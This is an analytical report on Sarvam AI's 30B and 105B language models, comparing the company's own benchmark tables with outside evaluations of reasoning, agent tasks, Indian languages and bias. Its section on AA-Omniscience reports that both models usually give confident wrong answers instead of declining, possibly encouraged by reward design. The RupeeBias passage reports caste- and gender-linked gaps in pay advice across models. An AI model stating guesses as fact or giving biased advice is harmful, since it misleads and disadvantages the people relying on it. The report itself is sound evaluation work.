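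It's hard to tell which score is right. 88.3 appears in three places, but Sarvam may have copied it from one to another. The scores of 88.3 without tools and 96.7 with them also match Sarvam 105B's exactly. Sarvam 30B trails Sarvam 105B by 11 to 13 points on the other three contest problem sets, so identical AIME scores would be odd. But 88.3 isn't implausible for a model of this size, since Qwen3-30B has similar HMMT scores and gets 85.0 on AIME.

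The two scores could also come from different test runs. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a score of 80.0 equals 24 correct answers, while 88.3 equals 26.5, which must be an average over at least two runs. A different limit on reasoning length could produce a gap this large. Infinity Compliance's *Sarvam unveils two new large language models* reports that Sarvam promoted the 30B at launch as optimised for "efficient thinking", meaning better answers from fewer tokens. Sarvam hasn't explained the discrepancy, so for now the fairest reading is that Sarvam 30B and Qwen3-30B are roughly level on AIME.

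The sources also conflict on Qwen3-Next's SWE-bench Verified score. The release post gives 34.46, while a user's copy of the 105B's model card on Hugging Face and a mirror of the original card both give 60.9. Sarvam 105B ranks third of four models if the lower score is used, more than 10 points ahead of Qwen3-Next, but last if the higher score is used, 16 points behind it.

Sarvam names no source for either figure. The 34.46 is the only score in these tables with two decimal places, which suggests that it came from a different source from the other scores. Sarvam 105B trails GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-120B at software repair whichever figure is used, so the choice of figure matters most for judging how weak it is at that task.

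The model cards also include Writing Bench, which the release post leaves out. Sarvam 105B ranks last of four models on it, and Sarvam 30B ranks fifth of eight. Sarvam may have dropped the test for space, but leaving it out makes the 105B look better. The 30B's card describes the settings for IF Eval but gives no score.

### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, reviewed the public scores of Indian models in August 2026 and found that the leading developers no longer report MMLU or Math500. They also saw signs of saturation in HumanEval and MBPP. They ran no tests of their own and relied on the company's scores for Sarvam.

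Small gaps on these tests mean little. Qwen3-30B's 0.6-point lead over Sarvam 30B on Math500 is three problems out of 500, and a 3.6-point lead on HumanEval is six problems out of 164.

Leaving out the four saturated tests changes some of the comparisons:

| Comparison | All tests (wins–losses) | Without saturated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and Gemma 27B | 7–1 | 3–1 |
| Sarvam 30B and Qwen3-30B | 5–10, AIME disputed | 5–6, AIME disputed |
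| Sarvam 30B and GPT-OSS-20B | 6–9, one tie | 5–6, one tie |
| Sarvam 105B and GLM-4.5-Air | 13–2 | 11–2 |
| Sarvam 105B and GPT-OSS-120B | 5–9 | 3–9 |
| Sarvam 105B and Qwen3-Next-80B | 11–3, SWE-bench disputed | 9–3, SWE-bench disputed |

On the harder tests, Sarvam 30B is nearly even with Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, which supports its launch claim better than the full table does. Sarvam 105B beats GPT-OSS-120B on three of the harder tests, compared with five tests in the full table.

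These counts treat a lead of half a point the same as one of 30 points, and three of the tests come from similar mathematics contests. They are useful for checking a claim like "outperforms most", but they don't measure how much better one model is than another.

The harder tests also show how far the best models have moved ahead. Agarwal and Jain list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, where Sarvam 105B scores 78.7, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 91.2 on BrowseComp, where Sarvam 105B scores 49.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are much newer, and Kimi K3 at least is far larger, so these gaps don't count against Sarvam's claim about models of its own size.

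Their comparison on HLE, 64.7 for Claude Opus 5 against 11.2 for Sarvam 105B, is less reliable because they label both scores "with tools", but Sarvam doesn't say that its model had tools on this test. They also report that no Indian model has published agentic coding results, which overlooks Sarvam's SWE-bench scores.

### Did the models see the questions in training?

If a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination, the model can score well partly by remembering them. Most of the tests in Sarvam's tables are old enough for this to be possible. MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP date from 2020 and 2021, and many websites have copied them. LiveCodeBench adds new contest questions to avoid contamination, but its sixth version ends in spring 2025, before the Sarvam models' knowledge cutoff of June 2025.

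The two HMMT contests fall on either side of that cutoff, which allows a rough check. If Sarvam's models had memorised the February problems, their scores should fall in November. They don't:

| Model | February 2025 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 73.3 | 74.2 | +0.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Average of the eight reasoning rivals | 75.4 | 75.2 | −0.2 |

The rivals' averages suggest that the two contests were about equally hard. Individual models' scores varied much more, with Nemotron 3 Nano falling by 10 points and OLMo 3.1 rising by 6.6, so this comparison could miss a small effect of memorization. Still, it is fairly good evidence that Sarvam's high scores in contest mathematics don't come mainly from having seen the answers. This evidence doesn't apply to MMLU or the coding tests.

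### Settings and borrowed scores

Developers can report accurate scores and still produce a misleading comparison. A score depends on the wording of the prompt, how long the model may reason, which tools it has, and the harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions).

Sarvam publishes some of its test settings in the model cards. It allowed up to 65,536 tokens for reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, and up to 32,768 for agentic ones. The sample code in the 105B's card allows at most 2,048 new tokens, and the sample command for the 30B allows 512. A developer who copied those limits would often cut the model off before it answered a hard problem, and would see much worse results than Sarvam reports.

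Sarvam also used a temperature of 1.0 for most tests. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so two runs at this setting can give different scores. Averaging several runs reduces the effect, but Sarvam doesn't report in the model cards how many runs it made. On AIME, Sarvam 105B leads Qwen3-Next by only 0.5 points, which is less than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth.

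A larger uncertainty is whether Sarvam ran the rival models itself or copied their published scores, which it doesn't say. The scores it lists for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MMLU are identical to those in OpenAI's model card, so it probably copied at least those. Copying is normal and protects rivals from careless testing by a competitor, but it mixes scores that different companies obtained in different ways.

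OpenAI's model card gives its models much higher SWE-bench scores than Sarvam's tables do. At the highest reasoning setting, it lists 60.7 for GPT-OSS-20B and 62.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 34.0 and 50.6 in Sarvam's tables. Sarvam 30B ties GPT-OSS-20B in Sarvam's table but trails it by about 27 points if OpenAI's figure is used. A weaker harness or shorter reasoning could explain the difference. If so, and if Sarvam's models were tested under the same conditions, the lower scores may be the fairer comparison. Sarvam names its harness, SWE-Agent, only for the 105B.

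OLMo 3.1 has another strange score, 58.7 on MBPP. It gets 95.1 on HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions, and every other reasoning model in the table scores above 91 on both. The likely cause is a problem with the test setup, such as a program failing to extract OLMo's code from its reply. Sarvam 30B's 34-point lead on MBPP is therefore probably weak evidence about either model.

Developer-run tests are therefore most useful for showing that a model can reach a certain level under good conditions. For example, Sarvam 30B almost certainly can solve hard contest problems, and anyone with the weights can check. The tests are much weaker evidence for ranking models that are a few points apart, because the developer chose the tests, the settings and the models to compare against, and could see the results before deciding what to publish.

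### An entrance exam and a programming contest

Sarvam ran two small demonstrations on questions from 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff. Neither included a rival model, so they can't show that Sarvam's models are better than others.

The first test used JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Sarvam gave its 105B model the paper from the second shift on 28 January 2026, which had 25 questions each in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Sarvam took the questions and solutions from the website of Allen, a coaching company. The model can't read images, so for the 12 questions with diagrams, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a structured description for it to answer from.

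| Subject | Correct at first attempt | Correct in at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Chemistry | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Mathematics | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Total | 70 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The first column is the one to compare with a student's result. Under the exam's usual marking, which gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, the score there would come to about 275 out of 300. The perfect score in the second column counts a question as solved if either of two attempts was right, but a student can submit only one answer per question.

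Gemini's descriptions of the diagrams make the result slightly harder to interpret, because describing a circuit requires working out which parts are in series and which in parallel, and that can be much of the problem. But 63 of the 75 questions had no diagram, and Sarvam reports that most of the physics errors were on questions that had one. The exam is also very predictable. Coaching companies publish thousands of similar questions, so a model can do well on a new paper by having learned the standard types. That ability is useful for a tutoring product, which Sarvam demonstrates with questions from the same paper, but the exam is a weaker test of reasoning than unfamiliar problems would be.

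For the second demonstration, Sarvam used Codeforces Round 1080, a Division 3 round held in February 2026. Codeforces intends Division 3 for less experienced competitors. Each model wrote Python programs for the eight problems, and the site graded them.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Sarvam 105B | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

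Sarvam calls the results evidence of "genuine generalization" because the problems postdate the training data. The dates support this, and outside grading removes doubt about how Sarvam scored the answers. This makes the contest the cleanest of Sarvam's general tests, but it is also the smallest. With four successes in eight, a model's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the result is consistent with Sarvam 30B being as good as Sarvam 105B or far worse.

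The 105B solved no more problems in three further attempts, so it probably could not solve the two it missed, at least in Python. Python is slow, so a correct method can still exceed the contest's time limit. Running Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on the same eight problems would have taken little effort and made the result more informative.

### The choice of rivals

Sarvam compared the 30B with fairly strong rivals. The model beats Gemma and Mistral on almost every test, but Sarvam also included Qwen3-30B and Nemotron 3 Nano at launch. In March it added GLM 4.7 Flash, which beats Sarvam 30B on every reasoning and agentic test in the table. Launch coverage often mentioned Gemma first, which would have given readers a more favourable impression than the table does.

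Sarvam compared the 105B with fewer models, and older ones. The three of similar size came out between July and September 2025. The larger models are older still, and Sarvam calls them "previous-generation". By March 2026, DeepSeek had replaced R1 with V3.2, and Anthropic had replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sarvam defends its choice by saying that newer models come from companies with much larger training clusters and budgets. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge Sarvam's engineering, but a customer choosing a model in March would have wanted to see the newer models included.

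The case for the 105B therefore depends heavily on its wins over GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next. Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on thirteen of Sarvam's fifteen tests, but Artificial Analysis ranks it below GLM-4.5-Air in outside testing.

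## Outside tests of general ability

The main outside evidence on the two models' general ability is Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2 April 2026). On the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, Sarvam 105B scored 18 and Sarvam 30B scored 12. Both scores are for the March versions in reasoning mode.

Sarvam presented the smaller model as competitive with Gemma 27B, Qwen-30B and GPT-OSS-20B. On the same version of the index, Gemma scored 10, Qwen 22 and GPT-OSS about 24. By this measure, Sarvam 30B is competitive with Gemma, which doesn't reason before answering, but not with the other two.

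### What the index measured

Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models improve. Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, gave equal weight to agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The firm's page *Gemma 3 27B Instruct Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the ten tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | In Sarvam's tables? |
|---|---|---|
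| GDPval-AA | Produce documents and other files for realistic work tasks | No |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve simulated phone customers' problems with tools | Only within the Tau2 average |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer | No |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | No |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions that require reasoning over long documents | No |
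| AA-Omniscience | Answer hard factual questions, or decline when unsure | No |
| IFBench | Follow instructions that a program can check | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions meant to be very hard for AI | For the 105B only |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes |
| CritPt | Solve research problems in physics | No |

The tests are mainly in English, so the index says almost nothing about Sarvam's claim to lead in Indian languages.

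The next table adds the scores of some rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives the score for GPT-OSS-20B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the score for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model for phones and other devices. Both articles appeared within two weeks of the Sarvam results.

| Model | Index score | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
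|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 117 | 5.1 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 30 | about 30 | about 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 24 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | 106 | about 12 |
| Qwen3-30B (July 2025) | 22 | about 30 | 3.3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | 106 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Sarvam 30B | 12 | 32.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Sarvam-M | 8 | 23.6 | 23.6 |

Sarvam 105B more than doubled Sarvam-M's score. But it scored below GPT-OSS-20B, which has a fifth as many total parameters and came out seven months earlier. The best closed models in April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 57, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 51.

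### Agent tasks

Sarvam 105B did relatively well on some agent tasks. Artificial Analysis gives it 25 on a separate agentic index, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3, an American model built on GLM-4.5-Air, at 20. On GDPval-AA, where a language model compares two systems' work and picks the better, the 105B has a rating of 773 and GLM-4.5-Air has 665. If these ratings work like chess ratings, a 108-point lead means the 105B's work would be picked about 65% of the time. Sarvam's own tables also show the 105B ahead of GLM-4.5-Air in customer service and web search.

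Newer and smaller models do much better. Gemma 4 26B A4B, with about 4 billion active parameters, scores 32 on the agentic index, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B, with about 3 billion, scores 44.

Terminal-Bench Hard produced the worst results. Its 44 tasks include modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password, installing Windows XP and training a text classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that each model attempts every task three times and succeeds only if the result passes all of the task's checks. That makes 132 attempts, so the published percentages convert to these counts:

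| Model | Score | Successes in 132 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20.5% | 27 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 9.1% | 12 |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3% | 3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.5% | 2 |

The one-success difference between the Sarvam models is not meaningful, but the gap to GLM-4.5-Air is too large to be chance. It is also proportionally much larger than the gap on SWE-bench Verified in Sarvam's own tables. One possible reason is that Sarvam's models badly handled the format of Terminus 2, the harness Artificial Analysis uses for every model. In that case the score would be a poor measure of programming knowledge, but trouble with the format would still be a real weakness, because a useful agent has to work with software its developer didn't choose.

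### Wrong answers and the Omniscience score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities, each with one short, exact answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The model can't look anything up, and it is told that declining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

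The score counts wrong answers against right ones:

Omniscience score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 15 right and 75 wrong, and declines 10. Its score is 15 − 75 = −60, the same as Sarvam 105B's. If it had also declined the 75 questions it got wrong, it would have scored +15 with the same knowledge.

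Sarvam 105B's score of −60 means it answered at most 20% of the questions correctly and at least 60% wrongly, since right and wrong answers together can't exceed 100%. Sarvam 30B's score of −72 means it answered at most 14% correctly and at least 72% wrongly.

Jackson and colleagues also define a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right. In the example, it is 75 out of 85, or 88%. The Sarvam models' scores imply rates of at least 60% and 72%. So when these models can't answer a question like this correctly, they usually give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis also attributes both models' low scores to high hallucination rates and to attempting far more questions than they decline.

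A model can know little and still score much better. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right in the original tests, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its score works out to about −6. Oddly, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 models in the paper, though none of the 36 came close to declining everything.

Jackson and colleagues filtered out easy questions, so these results don't mean that most of what Sarvam 105B writes is false. The model also relies less on its memory in products that give it relevant documents or a search tool. The score matters most when the model has neither, for instance when a student asks for a date and can't tell whether the model remembered it or guessed.

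Size only partly explains the low scores. Artificial Analysis notes that smaller models tend to score lower, and the two leading open models under 32 billion parameters got −42 and −45. But Gemma 4 E2B, with 5.1 billion parameters in total, got −24. It can't plausibly answer more questions correctly than Sarvam 105B, so it must decline to answer more often. Sarvam's reinforcement learning may have encouraged guessing. If a grading program rewards only correct answers, declining earns the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. Sarvam also used rubrics, which could have rewarded admitting uncertainty, but it hasn't published them.

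### Why Sarvam's tables look better

Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on thirteen of the fourteen tests in Sarvam's release post but scores five points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, largely because the two sources test different things. Seven of the ten tests in the index have no equivalent in Sarvam's tables. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, it dropped MMLU Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, which all appear in Sarvam's tables. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article, describes the change as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks.

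Contest mathematics, Sarvam's strongest subject, therefore no longer counts. Sarvam does seem to be good at it. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Sarvam 30B solved 91% of translated AIME 2026 problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 79% for Qwen3-30B.

A single bad result can also lower a model's index score substantially. Coding made up a quarter of the index and had only two tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. If the two counted equally, the 19-point gap on Terminal-Bench Hard would account for about 2.4 of the five points between Sarvam 105B and GLM-4.5-Air.

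Artificial Analysis also gives every model the same prompts and surrounding software, while Sarvam appears to have copied at least some of its rivals' scores. The choice of source can change which model comes out ahead. Sarvam's table gives GPT-OSS-20B 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, nine points below Sarvam 30B. Design for Online's *OpenAI*, a catalogue entry for the same model, lists 77.7, which would put it well ahead of Sarvam 30B. The catalogue doesn't say which version of the test it means, so the two figures may not be comparable, but the discrepancy puts Sarvam 30B's lead in doubt.

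Settings probably explain less. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, or the developer's recommended temperature if there is one, and allows answers up to the developer's maximum length. Sarvam ran most of its own tests at 1.0. These rules don't look unfair to Sarvam, and they also apply to its rivals.

Most of Sarvam's tests don't penalize wrong guesses. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question, such as those in MMLU, gains a quarter of a mark on average. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. A model that always answers will therefore look better on tests like MMLU than on tests like AA-Omniscience.

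### Do fewer active parameters excuse the scores?

One possible defense of the Sarvam models is that they use less computation per token than their rivals. Artificial Analysis writes that Sarvam 30B activates fewer parameters than the models it is compared with, and that Sarvam 105B activates fewer than its four peers.

The second statement is wrong about GPT-OSS-120B. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) lists 5.1 billion active parameters for that model, half as many as Sarvam 105B uses. GPT-OSS-120B also scores 15 points higher than Sarvam 105B. GLM-4.5-Air does use more active parameters than Sarvam 105B, but only about a sixth more.

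The defence is better for Sarvam 30B, which has 2.4 billion active parameters against 3 to 4 billion for its closest rivals. But GPT-OSS-20B scores twice as high and GLM 4.7 Flash two and a half times as high, while a model with a third fewer active parameters might reasonably score only a little lower. Gemma 4 E2B's result is the hardest to explain this way. It scores higher than Sarvam 30B with slightly fewer active parameters and less than a sixth as many in total, though it is newer and Google had much more experience and computing power.

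Active parameters alone don't determine how much compute an answer takes either, because some models generate more tokens than others. Running the index took 100 million output tokens for Qwen3.5 35B A3B and 73 million for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a gap large enough to offset a modest difference in active parameters.

Differences in training probably matter more. By the estimates above, Alibaba used about three times as much computing to pre-train Qwen3-30B as Sarvam used for its 30B model. That makes Sarvam's result more understandable as engineering, but it doesn't help a customer who can download either model for free.

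### Later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis has changed its tests several times since April, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell as the tests became harder, though the model itself didn't change. It scored 48 when it came out in August 2025 and about 24 in April 2026. It then scored 15 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs gpt-oss-20b*, and 9 in a later listing, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-20b (High)*.

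In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Sarvam 105B but showed no score for it on the current version of its index, 5.0.1. The closest to a recent score is 6.2, from LLMBase's *105B (high)*, a catalogue entry that uses Artificial Analysis's data but doesn't name the index version. Artificial Analysis's *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Gemma 3 27B Instruct* gives Gemma 3 a score of 5 after the changes. If all these figures come from similar versions, Sarvam 105B is still between Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B, as in April. The revised weights, Sarvam-105B-1711, have no outside index score yet.

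Other models of this size have improved quickly. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, around the time GPT-OSS-20B was scoring 15. Qwen 3.8 27B has fewer total parameters than Sarvam 30B, though it uses all of them for every token.

### The gap to frontier models

The survey by Agarwal and Jain compares Sarvam with the strongest models of August 2026. Both work at the Unique Identification Authority of India, the government agency behind the Aadhaar identity system. Their tables rely on the developers' own scores and inherit any problems in them. For each test they list the best score among four frontier models, three "comparable" foreign models and several Indian ones. On these four tests, the best Indian score is Sarvam 105B's:

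| Test | Sarvam 105B | Best comparable model | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 87.2 (Inkling) | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 77.1 (Inkling) | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |
| MMLU Pro | 81.7 | not reported | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | not reported | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The gaps look larger when measured by errors. Sarvam 105B gets about 42 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong, compared with 25 for Inkling and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BrowseComp, Sarvam 105B fails about half of the tasks, while Kimi K3 fails fewer than one in ten. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap between Sarvam 105B and the best models has probably grown.

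Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, is a poor comparison for a mid-sized model. Agarwal and Jain define their comparable group as models with about 12 to 50 billion active parameters. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, four times as many as Sarvam 105B, and about 975 billion in total, nine times as many. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which is also in the group, would be a much fairer match, with about 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It doesn't appear in these rows because the tables show only the best score in each group.

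### What a missing score means

Agarwal and Jain found no scores for Indian models in cybersecurity, image understanding or scientific research. Of the twelve organisations that the IndiaAI Mission supports to build models, only Sarvam had published results across several areas. Agarwal and Jain argue that a missing score isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the developer may not have run the test or may have kept the result private. Leading companies also leave gaps, as Anthropic did when it published no Terminal-Bench 2.1 result for Claude Opus 5.

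To separate the quality of the evidence from the quality of the models, they propose a Benchmark Maturity Index. It gives each area 0 to 2 points on each of four questions:

- whether developers agree on a common test
- how many of the four frontier models report a score
- whether anyone other than the developer has checked the scores
- how widely Indian models report scores

General ability gets 7 points out of 8, coding 6, and agent tasks 5. Cybersecurity, image understanding, video and scientific research get 2 each. Indian languages also get 2, but out of 6, because the question about frontier models doesn't apply. The totals measure how good the public evidence is, not how good Indian models are. Agarwal and Jain call the index exploratory and haven't tested whether other raters would give the same points.

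The zero for independent checking of agent tasks is doubtful, because Artificial Analysis had published agentic results for both Sarvam models in April. Those results use different tests from the three in the survey, so a strict rater might still exclude them. One more point would move agent tasks from "moderate" to "high".

Developers choose which scores to publish and tend to publish good ones, so a missing score is weak evidence of a poor one, especially if the developer reports many similar tests. Agarwal and Jain write that nobody can tell from public data whether the lack of Indian scores in agentic coding reflects ability or only reporting. Their warning is right but goes a little too far. Sarvam 105B succeeded in two of 132 attempts on Terminal-Bench Hard, which suggests that, for this model, limited ability is at least part of the reason.

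### Bias and safety

Outside tests of the models' safety are scarce. The closest is *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias in advice about pay and prices. It tested nine models, including Sarvam 105B, with 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish. The prompts asked, for example, what salary a new engineering graduate should expect, or what a freelance developer should charge. Otherwise identical prompts differed in one detail about a person, such as caste, religion, home region, gender or disability.

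The study measures the gap between two answers as a percentage of their average. If a model suggests Rs 11 lakh a year to one graduate and Rs 9 lakh to an otherwise identical one, the gap is 20%. The average gap across all nine models was 20.2%. This average doesn't show how Sarvam 105B compares with the others, but it shows that the problem isn't specific to one developer. Nair and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could, so the models might behave differently in their usual mode.

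*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for the Indian context, covers Sarvam-M but neither of the newer models. There seems to be no published outside test of whether Sarvam 30B or Sarvam 105B refuses dangerous requests, or of how easily users can get around its refusals. Sarvam has published no safety scores either. Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Anyone with the weights could run similar tests.

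## Tests in Indian languages

Sarvam claims state-of-the-art results in Indian languages for both models, and its own test supports this by a wide margin. Outside tests support only part of the claim. In the broadest outside test, from October 2026, a version of the 105B model was the most useful of ten models in conversation, but Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B beat it on most other tasks. Sarvam 30B also did fairly well in conversation, but it trailed on exam questions and scored close to zero in some translation tests.

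### IndiVibe, Sarvam's own test

Sarvam's test, IndiVibe, starts from 110 prompts in English: 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. Sarvam AI translated each prompt into all 22 scheduled languages and provides each translation both in the language's usual script and in Latin letters. For each opponent, that makes:

110 prompts × 22 languages × 2 scripts = 4,840 comparisons

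In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 judges their answers on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness, and verbosity. For usefulness, Gemini 3 is also given a reference answer in English, which Sarvam generated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Sarvam says it uses English references because checking complex reasoning directly in a low-resource language gives noisy results.

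On average, Sarvam 105B won 90% of comparisons overall and 84% on science, mathematics and coding. Sarvam 30B won 89% and 87%. These averages are hard to interpret because Sarvam's text doesn't name the opponents, and a high win rate means little against a weak one. The smaller model's better result on technical prompts suggests that the two models faced different opponents, in which case their win rates don't show which is better.

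The averages do suggest where the 105B is strongest. Technical prompts make up 60 of the 110, so an overall rate of 90% and a technical rate of 84% imply that it won about 97% of the general chat comparisons. For the 30B, the same calculation gives about 91%. (This assumes that Sarvam averaged over the same criteria in both cases.)

Results for a single language are much less precise than the overall average. For one language in one script there are only 110 comparisons, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

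1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 110 comparisons and a 90% win rate, the margin of error is 5.6 percentage points. For two evenly matched models it is 9.3 points, so a 58% win rate in romanized Odia would not show that one model was better. If all 4,840 comparisons were independent, the margin for a 90% win rate would be 0.8 points. The true margin is larger because the comparisons repeat the same 110 prompts 44 times.

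Translated prompts also limit what the test can measure. They reflect what mattered to the people who wrote them in English, and few people in India would phrase a question the way a translator does. The romanized text makes the test more realistic. The prompts are public, so developers, including Sarvam, can tune later models to them.

### MILU and knowledge of India

MILU is a multiple-choice test built from Indian examinations, with an emphasis on knowledge about India. It covers ten Indian languages and English. Sarvam's release post leaves it out, but Sarvam AI gives these scores on the download page for Sarvam 30B:

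| Model | MILU score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.6 |
| Sarvam 30B | 76.8 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 69.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 69.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 67.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.8 |

Second of eight is a good result, but it doesn't support the same page's claim of state-of-the-art performance in 22 Indian languages "for its model size", because Qwen3-30B is the same size and scored higher. Sarvam's focus on India seems to have helped against some rivals. Its model leads Gemma 27B by 7.6 points on MILU, twice its lead on the English knowledge test MMLU. However, it trails Qwen3-30B by more on MILU than on MMLU.

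NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU and found questions that referred to missing charts, answer choices that referred to missing statements, and duplicate options. They removed 3,567 entries, repaired 751 and released the result as MILU 1.5. The three models they tested on both versions, including Sarvam 30B, each scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the new one, so the errors had lowered their scores but had little effect on their ranking.

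### The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat evaluation

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes the larger project that included the audit. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat assembled tests in Indian languages covering chat, instruction following, mathematics, science, knowledge, code and translation. Some already existed, including MILU and IndiVibe. Others were English benchmarks that they translated with leading language models and partly checked with native speakers. They then tested ten open-weight models using the same software, without giving them worked examples.

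Neither institution is fully independent of Sarvam. NVIDIA helped build Sarvam's models and sells the chips they run on, but it also develops the Nemotron models, which make up three of the ten in the test. Sarvam's founders, Kumar and Raghavan, co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced IN22, one of the translation tests, and Kumar also co-founded AI4Bharat. These ties to Sarvam give the testers some reason to favour it, but the results are often unflattering, especially for the 30B.

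The table shows some of the results. Most scores are percentages or points out of 100, but those for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two chat tests translated from English, appear to be out of 5.

| Test | sarvam-105b-1026 | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-30B | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiVibe, usefulness | 83.0 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 31.4 | sarvam-105b-1026 |
| IndiVibe, fluency | 80.1 | 60.6 | 80.3 | 31.9 | Gemma 4 31B |
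| AlpacaEval, usefulness | 4.12 | 3.01 | 4.90 | 3.53 | Gemma 4 31B |
| Arena-Hard, correctness | 3.13 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 2.32 | Gemma 4 31B |
| Following every instruction in a prompt | 82.9 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 66.7 | Muse-Glimmer-30B, 85.3 |
| MILU 1.5 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 78.7 | Nemotron-3.5-Super, 90.1 |
| IndicQuest-v2, facts about India | 51.2 | 36.6 | 61.8 | 34.2 | Nemotron-3.5-Super, 66.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 72.5 | 59.7 | 84.4 | 58.5 | Nemotron-3.5-Super, 88.2 |
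| MATH-500 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 92.2 | Gemma 4 31B |
| HumanEval, code | 97.2 | 93.3 | 99.7 | 79.8 | Gemma 4 31B |

The larger Sarvam model does well across the abilities tested. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat averaged the scores with equal weight for each ability, it finished in the top three with Gemma 4 31B and NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5-Super. But Gemma, with less than a third as many parameters as the Sarvam model, beat it on 27 of the 33 measures in the full results, lost on five and tied on one. Sarvam's claim to outperform "significantly larger" models in Indian languages is hard to maintain when a smaller model does better on most measures. Sarvam's March tables did not include Gemma 4, so this result is better evidence about whether the claim holds today than about whether it was fair when Sarvam made it.

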